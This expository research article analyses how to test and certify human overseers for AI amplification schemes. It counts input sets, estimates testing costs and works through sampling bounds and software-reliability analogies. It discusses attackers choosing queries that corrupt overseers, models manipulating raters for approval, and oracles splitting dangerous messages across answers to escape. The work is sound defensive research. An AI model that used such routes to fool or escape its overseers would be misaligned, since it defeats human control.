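# Testing and certifying human overseers over a bounded set of inputs

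## Certifying a human overseer: the proposal and its terms

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person whose judgements train, check or direct an AI system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that a program can score a game of Go without help, but for most tasks a person has to demonstrate good performance or judge it. The system then depends on that person's judgement staying sound. An argument, a threat or a misleading presentation could corrupt or fool the overseer, and the AI system would learn from their bad judgements.

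One proposed defence restricts the overseer to a finite list of inputs. The developer draws up the list and tests in advance whether anything on it misleads or corrupts the overseer. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, supplied the reasoning behind the idea. William Saunders, who took part in the online discussion of Christiano's work, gave the plainest description of the kind of overseer it requires.

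A query is everything the overseer sees before giving one answer, including any earlier results that reach them from elsewhere. The bounded input set is the list of allowed queries, and N is the number of queries on it. An attack is a query that reliably makes an overseer stop acting honestly and cooperatively, or give a seriously wrong judgement that the attacker chose.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) suggests a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail and a "human adversarial example" as possible attacks. The last would be an input designed to fool a person the way doctored images fool image classifiers. Christiano's definition of an attack is narrower than the one above, covering only messages that make someone stop cooperating. The wider definition also covers cases where an attacker fools an honest overseer into approving a dangerous plan.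 It suits experiments too, because researchers can measure a wrong judgement much more easily than a change of loyalty.

An attack on an overseer can arise without anyone intending it. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise the satisfaction its users report may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Training for approval amounts to a search for whatever wins approval, and an input that breaks the overseer's judgement may win a lot of it. A model that imitates the overseer closely enough will also inherit the overseer's weaknesses, so the same input would work on the model.

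### Why extra copies of the same person do not help

Christiano separates attacks from failures that happen by chance. His example of a chance failure is an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, which might strike him on one day in a million. He imagines many copies of himself working together, which becomes practical once a trained model stands in for him and a computer can run many copies of it. If ten copies share a task and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, the chance that two or more fail on the same day is about 4.5 in 100 billion. When only one fails, the others can overrule it.

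That arithmetic depends on the copies failing independently, but they don't when under attack. If a clever argument persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the group, it will persuade all ten, because they are the same man reading the same words, and a majority vote would then approve the sabotage.

Saunders notes that a corrupted copy can also try to pass the attack on to the others, and that the first corruption may happen by accident or come from the original input. The more copies work on a problem, the more chances there are for one to become corrupted.

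Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for the task of combining overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. He approaches this task with a method for answering hard questions, which he developed for a different purpose.

### Answering a question in pieces

Amplification means answering a hard question by splitting it among many copies of an overseer, each of whom handles a small part. For example, one copy might break the question "Did the Smoot–Hawley tariff start the Great Depression?" into "When did the tariff become law?", "When did the Depression begin?" and "Is the first date earlier than the second?" The answers are 1930, 1929 and no. The copy who asked then concludes that the tariff did not start the Depression, though it may have made it worse. The copy who compared the dates saw only two numbers, so even a brilliant, dishonest essay on trade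 policy could not have influenced that comparison.

Christiano and colleagues turn this into a training method. A human expert receives a question and poses a subquestion to an AI assistant, which answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the expert writes a final answer. The assistant then trains on the final answers until it can produce them in one step, which makes it a better helper for the next round. If all goes well, the assistant eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert, all of which share the expert's flaws.

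Their experiments provide no evidence about people, because a hard-coded algorithm split up the tasks in place of the human. The five tasks were toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The assistant learned them almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. The paper cautions that these results don't show whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks.

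### The argument from simple pieces

The security argument adds a measure of how complex a query is. Christiano bases this measure on how rarely a well-meaning process for picking questions would come up with the query, and he expects a better definition to replace it.

1. The group answers a query of complexity k by breaking it into pieces that are each less complex than k, and it breaks those pieces down in turn.
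2. The splitting stops at a foundational level, k⁰, where queries are too simple to break down any further.
3. The simplest attack that works on a single person has complexity kᴬ.
4. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the group can keep splitting any query until every piece falls below kᴬ. No query below kᴬ is an attack, so every piece is safe.
5. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than kᴬ. The group is harder to attack than the individual.

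In an invented example, foundational queries have a complexity of 20 and the simplest attack has a complexity of 30. When a hostile query of complexity 50 arrives, the group divides it until no piece has a complexity above 29, so nobody sees an attack. Christiano then hopes to repeat the procedure with groups in place of individuals, raising the threshold each time, until nobody could feasibly build an attack. The argument fails if the simplest attack has a complexity of 15, because that attack is no more complex than a foundational query and no amount of splitting is guaranteed to remove it.

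Somebody has to split the query, and a person who read the query of complexity 50 in order to divide it would already have been exposed to the attack. To avoid this, Christiano proposes a procedure he calls meta-execution, in which nobody reads the whole query. A copy of the overseer receives a short message containing pointers, which are labels for material the copy has not opened. The copy can open one pointer, ask another copy about what is behind a pointer, or reply. In the tariff example, a copy could receive "When did this event happen?" with the event's name behind a pointer, and pass the pointer on unopened.

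The same example shows why Christiano expects sub-questions to be simpler than the questions they come from. "When did this event happen?" could be part of answering thousands of different questions, so someone who controls the original question has little control over what the person at the bottom reads.

Christiano writes that the hope requires a procedure for splitting, a suitable notion of complexity, and arguments that everything above k⁰ breaks into simpler pieces, that everything below k⁰ is safe, and that a group of well-behaved individuals behaves well. He has scaled back his claims about some of these. In a note added to an earlier essay, he still called the basic approach plausible but conceded that meta-execution could not work on its own. In the discussion under Christiano (2018), *Prize for probable problems*, he told the AI safety writer Wei Dai that one of Dai's comments had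 forced him to lower his overall goals for security amplification.

Testing applies to only one requirement on that list, the safety of all queries below k⁰. Because a ceiling on complexity leaves finitely many queries, a developer can in principle try them all on a person. The other requirements are matters for theory or for experiments on groups. But the scheme cannot do without the tested requirement, because the group's safety depends on the safety of what its members read.

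### The estimate of 10⁸ and 10³⁰

Christiano feels fairly safe relying on a set of 10⁸ foundational queries to contain no attack. He feels unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰, and does not know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

These figures are his judgement, and he reports no trials. He has in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues have briefed on every known problem, and he says the result would vary from person to person. He would be surprised if a brute-force search found an attack on a careful overseer, and he suspects that if it did, training could strengthen the overseer against that attack. He also thinks a dedicated team could afford a search of 10⁸ queries, but that cost needs to be checked separately.

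Saunders's version of the estimate differs slightly from Christiano's. Christiano writes about a hundred million queries drawn at random, while Saunders reports him as speculating that input sets of size 10⁸ would probably be safe. If the allowed set holds exactly 10⁸ queries, all equally likely, and a tester makes 10⁸ random draws from it, some queries will come up several times and about 37 per cent will never come up. A clean result would be evidence that attacks are rare, but tens of millions of allowed queries would remain untested.

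### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

Saunders wrote his post because he thought many readers of Christiano were wrongly imagining what he calls a high-bandwidth overseer. This is a human who takes an arbitrary request in ordinary language, spends between 15 minutes and a day on it, looks at as much of the material as time allows, and reads the results from the people or machines helping with parts of it. The main requirement is that the person is trying to be helpful.

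A low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a finite set. The restriction covers both the original query and the results of subqueries, because an answer from a corrupted copy of the overseer can carry an attack just as a question can. The overseer may forward material to other copies without looking at it. Shah (2018) writes in *The Alignment Newsletter #3* that such overseers look at only a sentence or two of text.

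A person with a whole document and an afternoon to consider it can use common sense and tacit knowledge, but nobody could list everything that such a person might read, let alone test it. A person who sees only fragments can be tested, but is less skilled. Christiano openly accepts this loss of skill; translation would suffer, for instance, because no one would see a whole sentence. Saunders adds that a finite list of queries would allow a developer to record the person's answer to each one and use the table of answers instead of the person. Shah thought it much less clear that such limited overseers could add up to anything capable.

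Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach. He also noted that readers might find the approach plausible because they pictured the high-bandwidth overseer, and then count Christiano's confidence as further support, even though that confidence was mostly in the low-bandwidth version.

Saunders warns that he is only summarising what he takes Christiano to mean, and that he could be mistaken. There is some evidence that his summary is reliable. Christiano had offered $10,000 for the best criticism of his approach, and he awarded Saunders $2,000 for a post that, according to the announcement of results in *Prize for probable problems*, "clearly explains a consideration / design constraint" likely to make people less optimistic. Wei Dai received $5,000, and Eric Langlois received $3,000 for arguing that a system can remain open to attack even when limited inputs protect each of its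 members.

Saunders's post was online by 18 April 2018, when a comment linked to it, and Shah summarised it in his newsletter on 23 April. The post interprets Christiano's essay *Universality and Security Amplification*, which must be older. Christiano had first published on security amplification in October 2016. The word "testing" became more prominent with each account of the proposal. Christiano proposed a brute-force search and hoped that analysis would take the case further, Saunders wrote of "various techniques" for verifying the overseer, and Shah described the plan simply as verifying "through testing".

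### What a certificate would claim

A certificate states a claim about an overseer's safety, along with the input set, conditions, confidence level and attacker that the claim assumes. If any of these is missing, the claim becomes hard to check. A sentence that is harmless in plain text may mislead in a crowded layout, and a person who handles it well when rested may handle it badly when tired. An attacker who can choose the next query is also far more dangerous than one who has to wait for a harmful query to come up by chance.

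Testing an overseer can expose the testers to attack, because they must look at what the overseer sees. In the comments on Saunders's post, people discussed using a large high-bandwidth system to design the low-bandwidth overseer. One commenter objected that if an attack had corrupted the system, the design it produced could contain the attack and corrupt the people checking it. An attack could also make the person under test dishonest, which would give them a reason to behave normally until the testing is over. A certificate therefore also has to state how the tester would recognise a failure.

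The strongest claim a certificate could make is that no allowed input is an attack. One counterexample would refute this claim, but to establish it, a developer would have to test every allowed input or show that the untested ones resemble the tested ones in every relevant way.

A weaker certificate would put a stated upper limit on the rate of attacks among queries drawn in a stated way. Suppose the limit is one in a million and the list holds 10⁸ equally likely queries. The certificate could then be true even with a hundred attacks on the list. That may be acceptable if only a few queries are asked and they arrive by chance. But a group of copies that answers a billion such queries could meet an attack about a thousand times, and an adversary who can choose the query needs to find only one attack.

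A developer might instead certify that a search of stated strength found no attack. How much this certificate shows depends on the attackers' skill and budget. If ten specialists spent a year trying to mislead an overseer and failed, this is evidence about attackers of roughly their ability. It is much weaker evidence about more capable attackers, even if the overseer and the list stay the same.

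The first of these claims implies the other two for the same overseer, list and conditions, provided that the search raises no false alarms, but neither of the others implies the first. Step 4 of Christiano's argument depends on the first claim because it requires every piece to be safe. The test he describes uses a hundred million random queries, with red teams looking for trouble. It can establish only the two weaker claims unless it happens to cover the whole list.

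## Counting the inputs and the cost of trying them all

Exhaustive search, which tests every member of the bounded input set, is the most direct way to show that the set contains no attack. The time it takes depends on the size of the set and how long each test takes. The set grows very quickly with each extra word, pixel or earlier result that the overseer may see.

### What fits into 10⁸ inputs

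In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders translates Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ into examples of what an overseer might look at. The exact counts below come from multiplication. For example, there are 26⁵ possible strings of five lowercase letters.

| What the overseer sees | Saunders's range | Exact count, lower end | Exact count, upper end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
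| Lowercase letters | 5 to 20 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 to 7 | 10⁸ | 10²⁸ |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 to 24 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Words of typical English | 10 to 38 | depends on how predictable English is | depends on how predictable English is |

Saunders rounds down every count except the one for two-word phrases, which is exactly 10⁸. His rounded figures are too low by at most a factor of 100, which matters little in a range that spans 22 orders of magnitude.

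The input size that Christiano trusts is therefore very small. "When did the tariff become law?" has six words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10²⁴ strings of that length. A query includes everything the overseer sees, so variations in presentation also increase the count. If each letter can be upper or lower case, the 12 million five-letter strings become 380 million, and a choice of ten font sizes would multiply that by ten.

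The figure for typical English looks more generous because it counts only the texts that someone writing ordinary prose is likely to produce. Ordinary prose is predictable, so each new word adds fewer possibilities than a free choice from the dictionary would. Ten words fit into 10⁸ possibilities only if each word carries about 2.7 bits of information, the equivalent of a choice among six likely candidates, and that seems low. At five bits a word, or 32 candidates, 10⁸ possibilities would cover only about five words, and ten words would allow around 10¹⁵ texts.

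An attacker doesn't have to write typical English. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings. If a developer tested the 10⁸ most likely texts and then let the overseer read any ten-word string, the tests would have covered one permitted string in 10³². Saunders's figure of ten words holds only if software blocks every string outside the tested list, including those that are merely odd or ungrammatical.

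The number of queries grows in the same way under Christiano's measure of complexity. He defines a query as having complexity k if his imagined process for picking questions would produce it with a probability of one in 2ᵏ. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so at most 2ᵏ queries can have a complexity of k or less. A ceiling of 20 allows up to about a million queries, and a ceiling of 30 allows up to about a billion. If the foundational questions turn out to be 10 units more complex than he hoped, the list to test may be a thousand times longer.

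### Earlier results and memory

Earlier answers also count towards the size of the input set. Suppose an overseer receives one of 1,000 queries together with two earlier answers, each of which can take 1,000 values. These three lists have only 3,000 entries in total, but the overseer can face 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10⁹ different inputs. Testing the entries one at a time would miss any pair of answers that misleads people only in combination. To keep the total below 10⁸, three lists of equal length could have at most 464 entries each, which is fewer than the 676 possible two-letter strings.

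Christiano's pointers keep the count of possible inputs down only while they stay unopened. Each pointer the overseer opens multiplies the count by the number of things it might have contained.

A judge who sees very little of an image can still have a lot of text to read. Saunders quotes Christiano on a game, inspired by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. Each supports a claim with simpler claims, and if they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at it. A pixel with 16 shades gives only 16 possible inputs. But one of Christiano's example claims, about the angle at which two lines meet around a cat's ear, is 19 words long. A judge who reads that sentence has an enormous input set, even if they see only one pixel.

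Memory also multiplies the count. If a person remembers m messages and each could have been any of N, there are Nᵐ possible histories. With N = 1,000, ten messages give 10³⁰ histories, the number with which Christiano feels unsafe. At one message every 30 seconds, ten messages take five minutes. If the order of the messages made no difference, the number would shrink by a factor of at most 3.6 million, leaving more than 10²³.

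A developer can clear the memory of a model that imitates the overseer, but not the overseer's own memory. Certifying a person therefore requires either counting their history as part of the query or assuming that it makes no difference, an assumption that would itself need testing.

### The cost in working hours

Answering 10⁸ queries once each, at 30 seconds per query, takes 3 billion seconds, or about 833,000 hours. That is 417 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. Collecting ten answers to each query, to check whether they are stable, would take about 4,170 person-years.

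| What the overseer may be shown | Possible queries | Time for one person at 30 seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 minute |
| Three lowercase letters | 17,576 | 146 hours |
| Four lowercase letters | 456,976 | 1.9 working years |
| Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁸ | 417 working years |
| One of 1,000 queries with two earlier results | 10⁹ | about 4,170 working years |
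| Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁴⁰ | about 4 × 10³⁴ working years |

Thirty seconds is generous for reading two words. At three seconds each, 10⁸ queries would take 42 person-years, which is still a whole career.

At $50 an hour, 833,000 hours of work would cost about $42 million, which a large company could pay. Dividing the work is harder than paying for it. If 417 people each spent a year on a different part of the list, each would be tested on only that part, and a query that has no effect on one person may still work on another. A certificate for a particular overseer therefore needs that overseer's own answers, or good evidence that the testers respond as the overseer would. At this pace, one person working full-time gets through 240,000 queries in a year, about half of the four-letter strings.

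The scheme may also need more than 10⁸ queries. Christiano describes a restricted overseer who can respond only to the billion most common queries, and 10⁸ tests would cover only a tenth of those, even with no repeats.

### How Christiano makes the search affordable

Christiano bases his own calculation on the people who write the queries. Someone who writes one every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year. (Working all 52 weeks would give nearly 250,000, so his figure leaves room for holidays.) Ten people would produce 2 million. He concedes that 30 seconds may be too little time, but he thinks this is offset because one round of writing can yield many queries and the overseer has to see only the candidates that might be attacks.

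He then suspects that "a little bit of selection pressure" would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. Selection pressure here means favouring queries that look likely to cause trouble.

Ten people who produce 2 million queries a year would need a gain of 50 to match 100 million random queries in one year. That is within Christiano's range, but the range is wide. The same people would need five years with a gain of 10 and about 18 days with a gain of 1,000. He reports no measurements that would narrow the range, and experiments would be needed to show whether AI attackers could supply the gain.

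A gain of 50 would not make the search exhaustive. Two million well-chosen queries might be as likely to expose an attack as 100 million random ones, but they would still leave 98 per cent of a list of 100 million untested. The gain is also an average over different kinds of attack. People who look for threats and clever arguments will find those sooner, but they may skip a dull pair of numbers that somehow leads the overseer to approve the wrong plan. For attacks of that kind, their search could be worse than a random one.

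### Exhaustive tests of mathematical software

Programmers routinely finish exhaustive searches of far more than 10⁸ cases. Computers often store numbers in a 32-bit format called single precision, and a function that takes one such number has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs.

In *There's Only Four Billion Floats—So Test Them All!*, the programmer Bruce Dawson (2014) describes a blog post that advertised fast new functions for rounding numbers. One function, meant to round up to the next whole number, gave wrong answers for many inputs, including 1. According to Dawson, trying every possible value would take about ninety seconds. The exhaustive test in *float test.cc* took 12 minutes on a single processor thread. A person who spent 30 seconds on each value would need about 17,900 working years.

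Researchers use the same method on harder functions such as sines and logarithms. The exact answer usually has infinitely many digits, and a function is "correctly rounded" if it returns the exact answer, rounded. *RLIBM-32* (2021) reports that libraries from Intel and the GNU project failed this standard on some single-precision inputs. In *RLibm-MultiRound*, Park, Kim and Nagarakatte (2025) wrote 24 new implementations of 12 functions and ran each one on every input under four rounding rules. In the 32-bit format alone, that takes about 17 billion runs per implementation. They checked every result against MPFR, a separate high-precision library, and found no errors.

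Park and colleagues also tested an older library that normally sets the computer to a particular rounding rule before it calculates. When they disabled that step, the library gave wrong results on about 100 inputs. Even if all 100 belonged to a single function, only one input in 43 million would be wrong, and a million random tests would most likely have missed them all.

Those 100 failures depended on a setting outside the input. With the switch in place, the old library was right on every value, so an exhaustive test under the usual setting would have found no errors. Similarly, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) report in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* that a function from the chip maker AMD was correct on all single-precision inputs under the usual rounding rule, but wrong on at least one input under another. They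 add that the same program can give different results on different processors. Park and colleagues could test all four rounding rules, but nobody has a complete list of the moods, distractions and degrees of tiredness in which an overseer might read a query.

The method breaks down when a function takes two numbers, because there are up to 2⁶⁴ pairs. At Dawson's speed, one machine would need about 12,000 years to try them all. Gladman and colleagues therefore switch from enumeration to a guided search:

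1. They divide the range of inputs into two halves and test about a million random values in each.
2. They look for the largest error in each half and continue with the more promising one. In practice they keep about 20 promising regions at every stage, so that one unlucky sample does not end the search in the wrong place.
3. They repeat this until a region is small enough to test completely.

Testers can state the largest error that exists for a function of one single-precision number, but for a function of two they can state only the largest error that anyone has found. A developer who has searched hard through a list of queries without trying them all can likewise report only the largest error found.

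Other testers also sample when there are too many inputs to try them all. *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026) reports tests of trigonometric functions on every single-precision value, but on only 10 billion random double-precision (64-bit) values, or roughly one in 1.8 billion. The test program in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) lets its user choose an exhaustive search or one that lasts seconds, minutes, hours or days. For a timed search, it first measures the average time per test on 100,000 inputs, then calculates how many inputs it can test in the time allowed. A developer could time an overseer in the same way. At 30 seconds a query, the overseer could answer 960 queries in an eight-hour day.

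These exhaustive searches succeed because each run takes little time, the function behaves the same way under the same conditions, and the tester knows the right answer. A human overseer is slow and may answer the same query differently on another day. A function is also unchanged after failing on an input, but if query 5,000 corrupts a person, all their later answers come from a corrupted overseer.

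The right answers may be the hardest part to supply. MPFR can compute the correct sine of a number, but nobody has an answer key for questions such as "Is this plan safe?" If a computer could answer every query on the list correctly, the developer could use it instead of the overseer. The developer can partly get around this by testing with questions someone can settle with more work, such as a date that a historian can look up. The developer then has to argue that the overseer is equally reliable on questions nobody can settle.

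### A list short enough to vet

When the list of inputs is very short, testers can try every input even if each test is slow. In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. The paper's "low-bandwidth oracle" may choose only from a list of answers that its designers know, or strongly suspect, to be safe.

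In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A longer list might contain the names of companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle would pick the company whose shares it predicts will do best over the next week. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each name could vet 3,000 companies in 25 hours.

The design limits what an AI system may send, while Saunders's low-bandwidth oversight limits what the overseer may receive. The design is easier to make safe because people write the question and only the answer comes from a possible attacker, whereas an attacker may have shaped the question that Saunders's overseer receives.

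Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider a narrower danger, that an answer could set the oracle free. They think a bare "yes" or "no" is highly unlikely to do so, and they report no trials on readers. But a false "yes" to "Is this reactor design safe?" could still produce a seriously wrong judgement. Counting each question with each possible answer gives twice as many entries as there are questions, compared with two if only the answers are counted.

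For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Christiano's argument depends on a similar quantity, the complexity of the simplest attack on a person. Nobody has measured either. Armstrong and O'Rourke use five bits, or 32 possible messages, as an example of a limit within which a designer might feel confident, whereas Christiano's 10⁸ is equivalent to about 27 bits.

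Several safe answers can also combine into a dangerous one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a question has 1,024 possible answers, or ten bits, so the designers ask two oracles for five bits each. Every five-bit message is safe by itself, but if nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can deliver half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that optimizes for rewards from later questions could do the same over time. Armstrong and O'Rourke want each oracle to optimize only for its next answer, and they prefer questions that break into parts people can verify one at a time before moving on.

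Without that verification, the designers would have to vet the combinations. At 30 seconds each, the 32 single messages take 16 minutes and the 1,024 pairs take eight and a half hours. There are more than a million sequences of four messages, and one person would need over four working years to read them.

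## What a clean sample of tests proves

When testing an overseer on every allowed query is impractical, a developer can use a random sample. If the overseer handles every sampled query well, the result supports an upper limit on how often the overseer would fail on queries drawn the same way.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a randomly drawn query makes the overseer fail. The overseer passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996. So if p were above about 3/n, at least 95 per cent of sets of n tests would include a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

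After 300 clean tests, for example, a tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100. The 95 per cent describes the method, which would wrongly clear an overseer with a higher failure rate at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this overseer's failure rate is below one in 100.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Time for one person at 30 seconds each | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
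| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 250 hours | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 12.5 working years | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 1,250 working years | 460 million |

The number of tests in the first row would take one person about six weeks. Someone who did nothing but take tests for 40 years would answer 9.6 million queries, which, with no failures, would put an upper limit of about three in 10 million on their failure rate. A team can take more tests and establish a lower limit, but that limit applies to the average across its members. Suppose 1,250 people each test for a year, and one of them fails on one query in a million, a hundred times the rate in the last row. That person still has a 79 per cent chance of getting through their own 240,000 tests without a failure.

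The rule also requires counting every test. One failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a tester who discards the failed run and starts again can no longer claim the stated confidence. Hiring can have the same effect. If 20 candidates each fail on exactly one query in 10,000, any one of them has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. A developer who hires that person and reports only their result overstates the evidence.

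If testers notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If a corrupted overseer hides every sign of corruption, clean tests don't establish any limit.

### One attack among 10⁸ queries

An attack may still exist even if the failure rate is low. If exactly one of 10⁸ equally likely queries is an attack, a tester who never repeats a query has an m/10⁸ chance of finding it in m tests. A 95 per cent chance therefore requires 95 million tests, or about 396 working years. Three million tests, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding the attack.

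Random draws do worse because they repeat queries. It takes 300 million draws to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting that one query. Seeing every query on the list takes 1.9 billion draws on average, or nearly 8,000 working years, and the last unseen query alone accounts for an average of 100 million of those draws. A tester who has the list should therefore cross off each query after testing it.

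These figures assume that the attack works every time the overseer sees it. If it works only half the time, 95 million distinct tests have a 47.5 per cent chance of exposing it.

A tester's prior opinion matters more than a modest sample here. If a tester thinks the list is equally likely to hold no attack or exactly one, three million clean tests raise their belief in "no attack" from 50 to 50.8 per cent. Ninety-five million raise it to 95 per cent.

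### Selection pressure in bits

So far the queries have come up by chance, but an attacker chooses them. We can use Christiano's measure of complexity to calculate how much that matters.

He imagines being asked to pick a query at random. To do so, he chooses a strategy at random from all those that aren't actively evil and follows it. For example, he might produce a random string of characters 5 per cent of the time, ask about an event in his life 2 per cent of the time, flip coins to work his way down a hierarchy of questions 15 per cent of the time, and do something else 80 per cent of the time. These figures are clearly informal, since they add up to 102 per cent. He also supposes that half the time he picks a random question and then takes a sub-question that arises in answering it.

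If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces a query Q, the query's complexity in bits is k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q).

An attacker may also choose queries at random from a distribution η. Christiano defines the complexity of η as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries Q. This number, k, is the attacker's selection pressure. An attacker who always sends the same query Q has η(Q) = 1, so their selection pressure equals that query's complexity.

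A limit on the attacker's success follows in three steps:

1. By definition, no query is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under η as under µ.
2. Adding up the probabilities of all the attacks shows that η hits an attack with at most 2ᵏ times the probability that µ does.
3. By the rule of three, 10⁸ clean draws from µ put its probability of hitting an attack below 3 × 10⁻⁸. The attacker's probability is therefore below 2ᵏ × 3 × 10⁻⁸.

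An attacker who draws n queries from µ and sends the most promising one applies at most log₂ n bits of pressure, because no query is more than n times as likely to be sent as it is to come up in a single draw from µ.

| Selection pressure | An attacker who could apply it | Limit on the chance of an attack after 10⁸ clean draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 bits | Sends one ordinary draw from µ | 3 in 100 million |
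| 10 bits | Picks the best of about 1,000 draws | 3 in 100,000 |
| 20 bits | Picks the best of about a million draws | 3 per cent |
| 25 bits | Picks the best of about 34 million draws | 100 per cent |

At about 25 bits the limit reaches 100 per cent, so the tests no longer rule anything out. The attacker may still fail, since there may be no attack to find. Running ten times as many tests offsets only 3.3 extra bits, so more testing soon becomes impractical. Limiting an attacker with 30 bits to a 1 per cent chance of success would take about 320 billion clean draws, or 1.3 million working years.

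A computer can easily generate 34 million short texts, but recognising the one that will mislead the overseer is harder. An attacker without a good model of the overseer may gain little from having so many to choose from.

A random test can cover very simple queries almost completely. At most 4.2 million queries can have a complexity of 22 bits or less, and each of them comes up about 24 times or more, on average, in 10⁸ draws from µ. The expected number that never come up is below 0.0002. If Christiano's foundational queries stayed within 22 bits, the random test he describes would therefore be practically exhaustive and could support the claim that no allowed input is an attack. With a limit of 23 bits, the expected number of missed queries could be as high as 56. On a list of 10⁸ equally likely queries, each has a complexity of 26.6 bits, and the test misses 37 per cent of them, which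 is too many to support that claim. Christiano gives no figure for the complexity of foundational queries.

By the same measure, splitting a question reduces the pressure when many other questions lead to the same sub-questions. Suppose each question has 16 sub-questions. Christiano picks a random sub-question half the time, so the probability of a sub-question is at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it. If 1,024 questions of 50 bits each lead to "When did this event happen?", its complexity is at most 45 bits. If only one such question leads to it, the bound is 55 bits, and splitting may not have reduced the pressure at all. An attacker would therefore prefer questions whose sub-questions are as unusual as the questions themselves.

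### Whether anyone could sample from µ

Christiano writes that there is "no way" his definition is the right one. He thinks a better definition would require splitting questions so that the links between questions and sub-questions form a "small set expander", a network in which the links from any small group of points lead mostly outside the group. This would make it harder for an attacker to use a few chosen questions to control a few chosen sub-questions.

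He also offers a variant of the measure that ignores a small part of the attacker's behaviour. Suppose an attacker sends ordinary draws from µ, but one time in 1,000 sends a particular query of 60 bits. The plain measure gives a selection pressure of about 50 bits. The variant can discard that one case in 1,000, which leaves almost no pressure, but the tester must then add 0.001 to the limit on the attacker's success. If the overseer answers 1,000 queries a day, that addition would permit an attack every day.

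The definition is also hard to apply. Nobody can list every strategy that isn't actively evil, let alone choose among them with known probabilities. Hired writers could produce queries, but their habits would shape the queries, and nobody could say how likely any particular query was. An attacker who sends a query the writers would never produce applies infinite pressure, so clean tests support no limit on the chance of failure.

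A developer could instead replace µ with a language model. The model assigns a probability to every text it might write, so the developer could draw samples from it and calculate the complexity of any incoming query. Software could then block any query above 22 bits. At most 4.2 million queries would remain, fewer than the 11.9 million strings of five lowercase letters, and one person could test each of them once in about 17.5 working years. The developer would no longer have to guess the attacker's distribution, but would have to show that an overseer who sees so few queries is still useful.

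### The limits that software engineers found

Engineers met the same problem when they began using computers to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. In civil aircraft, a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free running would justify claiming that a system met such a requirement.

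They used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). Even odds of 10⁹ failure-free hours therefore require 10⁹ failure-free hours of observation first. If we count queries instead of hours, 10⁸ clean tests give about a 9 per cent chance that the next billion queries will all be clean.

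A strong prior belief could close the gap, but it needs evidence of its own. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds that a system will survive a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, must believe in nearly that reliability before testing begins. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, their formula puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If somebody had established that five overseers from the same training programme were safe, the formula would put the chance that the sixth is safe at six in seven.

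Christiano would respond to any attack that testers find with further training, which may bring diminishing returns, as repairing software does. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose programmers fixed a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next was 289 units, and it had taken 22 times that long to get there. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but it had taken 70 times that long to get there. Frequent faults show up first, so later fixes remove faults that would rarely have caused trouble. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. Similarly, an overseer who has just been trained to resist one kind of argument may have become too suspicious of good ones, and the earlier clean tests only show how the person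 performed before the training.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached similar conclusions at NASA. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, they calculated that a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years. Human overseers can't be tested in parallel this way because, unlike copies of software, 10,000 people are not identical.

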